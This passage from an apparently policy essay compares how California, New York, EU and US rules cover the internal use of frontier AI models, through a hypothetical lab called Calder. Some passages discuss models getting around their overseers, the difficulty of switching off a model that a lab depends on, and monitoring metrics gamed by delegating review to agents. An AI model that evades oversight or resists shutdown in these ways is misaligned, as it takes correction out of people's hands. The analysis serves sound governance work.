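| Measure | Status | Does it reach internal deployment? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Yes, through risk plans and confidential summaries |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed, takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Yes, in nearly the same words |
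| California's SB 813 | Signed in September 2026 | It does not specifically require outsiders to examine delegation to agents |
| California's November recommendations | Proposed | Yes, through reports on automation |
| EU AI Act | In force for general-purpose models | Probably, for most models that a company puts to work in the EU |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Partly |
| Federal bills in the US | Pending | It varies |

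SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish a plan that explains how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around the people and systems that oversee it. Developers must also review their risk assessments before they release a model "or use it extensively internally", and send the state a confidential quarterly summary of the risks from internal use.

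Kwon and Casper point out that the law doesn't define "extensively". Suppose 30 Calder engineers occasionally ask a new model questions, and then one team lets it rewrite the training code. The second use is more dangerous even though it involves fewer people, and Calder has to decide for itself whether either is extensive. A threshold based on automation levels or permissions would be clearer than one based on the number of users.

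Developers also set their own criteria for when a changed model requires a new disclosure. If Calder ignores any change that improves a model by less than 5 per cent, it could make sixty improvements of 1 per cent in a quarter, a compounded gain of 82 per cent, without reporting any of them separately. Its quarterly summary might mention the overall gain, but only in Calder's own words. According to CBS News, Anthropic has warned investors that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them properly. A regulator that hears from Anthropic four times a year would find it even harder to keep up.

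New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to register with the state and renew every two years. This fills a gap in California's law, which leaves the state to work out which companies it covers. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, but both states require a report within 24 hours if people face imminent death or serious injury.

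California protects employees who raise concerns better than New York does. Large developers in California must provide an anonymous reporting channel and give employees who use it monthly updates on the investigation. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent in New York's law. But California's protection covers only employees whose work involves managing the risk of serious incidents. Ines, who maintains Calder's training code, might not qualify even if she discovered a problem before any safety specialist did.

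Neither state can independently check what a company reports. SB 813, which California's governor signed on 9 September 2026, provides for independent verification organisations, which could do some of this checking. How much they achieve may depend on who selects and pays them, as it did with the pollution auditors in Gujarat. Pistillo and colleagues include SB 813 among the measures that mostly do not require outsiders to assess what a laboratory delegates to agents.

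A report to the governor from California's Government Operations Agency, dated 16 November, recommended that the state require companies to report automation levels much as Anthropic has done voluntarily. This would allow comparisons between laboratories for the first time, if they all rated their tasks in the same way.

The EU's AI Act covers internal use less directly. Its duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025 and apply once a company places a model on the market. The Act also covers AI systems that a company puts into service "for own use", and under one of its explanatory notes, a model inside such a system counts as placed on the market. The Act's limits in this area are untested, but Kwon and Casper conclude that most models doing real work inside a company in the EU fall under it once engineers connect them to tools and company systems. They don't think the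 exemption for scientific research would protect a company that uses AI to build commercial models.

The accompanying Code of Practice sets out how companies can meet their duties. Companies that sign it agree to assess serious risks throughout a model's life and to report serious incidents even if they never release the model. The Code also requires an update when new tools or more computing capacity make a model materially more capable, though the company judges what is material.

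But a company owes a detailed report on a model only when it places that model on the market. Kwon and Casper infer that for purely internal models, European regulators will mainly see a general description of the company's safety procedures. This is in tension with their other conclusion, because if a model used inside the company counts as placed on the market, the company should arguably owe a detailed report on it too. The European authorities could settle the question by confirming that such reports are required.

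The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, one of several bills before Congress, was introduced in September 2025. It would require developers to give the government code, training data and model weights on request, but its ban on unapproved deployment covers only models that leave the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper also see a circular problem, because officials can't request material from a developer they don't know about, and a model kept inside a company gives them no sign that it exists.

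Two bills from July 2026, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, would give cabinet members emergency powers over dangerous AI. Such powers would work better if laboratories could operate without their models. An official who orders Calder to switch off its main model will hesitate if Calder can truthfully reply that nobody could then run its security systems. As Kwon and Casper describe them, SB 53, the RAISE Act and the European rules do not require a laboratory to show that it could operate without its main model. A government could add this requirement with little effort by asking for the results of a rehearsal in which the laboratory works without the model.

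### Objections

Critics of reporting rules often cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. Suppose Calder promises to deal with flags within an hour on average. If agents close 90 per cent of them in a minute each and people take nine hours on each of the rest, the average is 55 minutes. Calder has kept its promise by delegating more of the review to agents, which the measure was supposed to reveal. Pistillo and colleagues anticipate this problem and want companies to report agent-resolved flags separately. Regulators can also vary the planted flaws and keep them secret, so that a company can do well only by getting better at finding flaws.

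Auditors can also come to serve the interests of the companies they audit. The Gujarat experiment assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund, but neither the Accord nor voluntary embedding does either. A government could require both measures without deciding what counts as a safe model. It would still need enough qualified evaluators, and many now work for the laboratories.

Companies object that disclosure could reveal their secrets, and some of it could. Rivals might learn from details of how Calder divides its computing capacity which research it considers promising. A list of the flaws its monitors miss would be useful to attackers and perhaps to future models, which learn from public text. But publishing the list of decisions reserved for people would reveal almost nothing of commercial value. Companies could give the sensitive figures to a regulator in confidence,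 as Pistillo and colleagues suggest, and publish the rest. The public would then have to trust the regulator, so it would help if the regulator at least published whether each laboratory had passed.

The hardest objection concerns competition. Anthropic has argued that if one laboratory paused alone, "it would change who the front-runner is" but achieve much less than a joint pause, according to News Times' *AI could soon improve without human intervention, Anthropic says* (2026). Anthropic thinks a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced laboratories, agreed conditions for starting and ending it, and someone to oversee it. According to thezvi's reading of the S-1, the company has also told investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to "close the loop" by having its models improve themselves. A business with that plan will be reluctant to keep people in any step that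 slows it down.

This is a strong argument against a long pause by one company, but a much weaker one against measures that take little time. Publishing a list of reserved decisions delays nothing, though making those decisions carefully does take time. If Calder's committee spent two days on each of 15 decisions a year, and all work stopped while it deliberated, Calder would lose 30 days, or about 8 per cent of the year. The real loss would be smaller, because most work could continue.

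A law that applied to every laboratory in its territory would remove most of the competitive disadvantage there, but laboratories would still fear competitors abroad. Practising work without the main model and keeping reserve models would help even without a law. These preparations take some time, but a laboratory that has made them loses less ground to rivals if it later has to switch its main model off.
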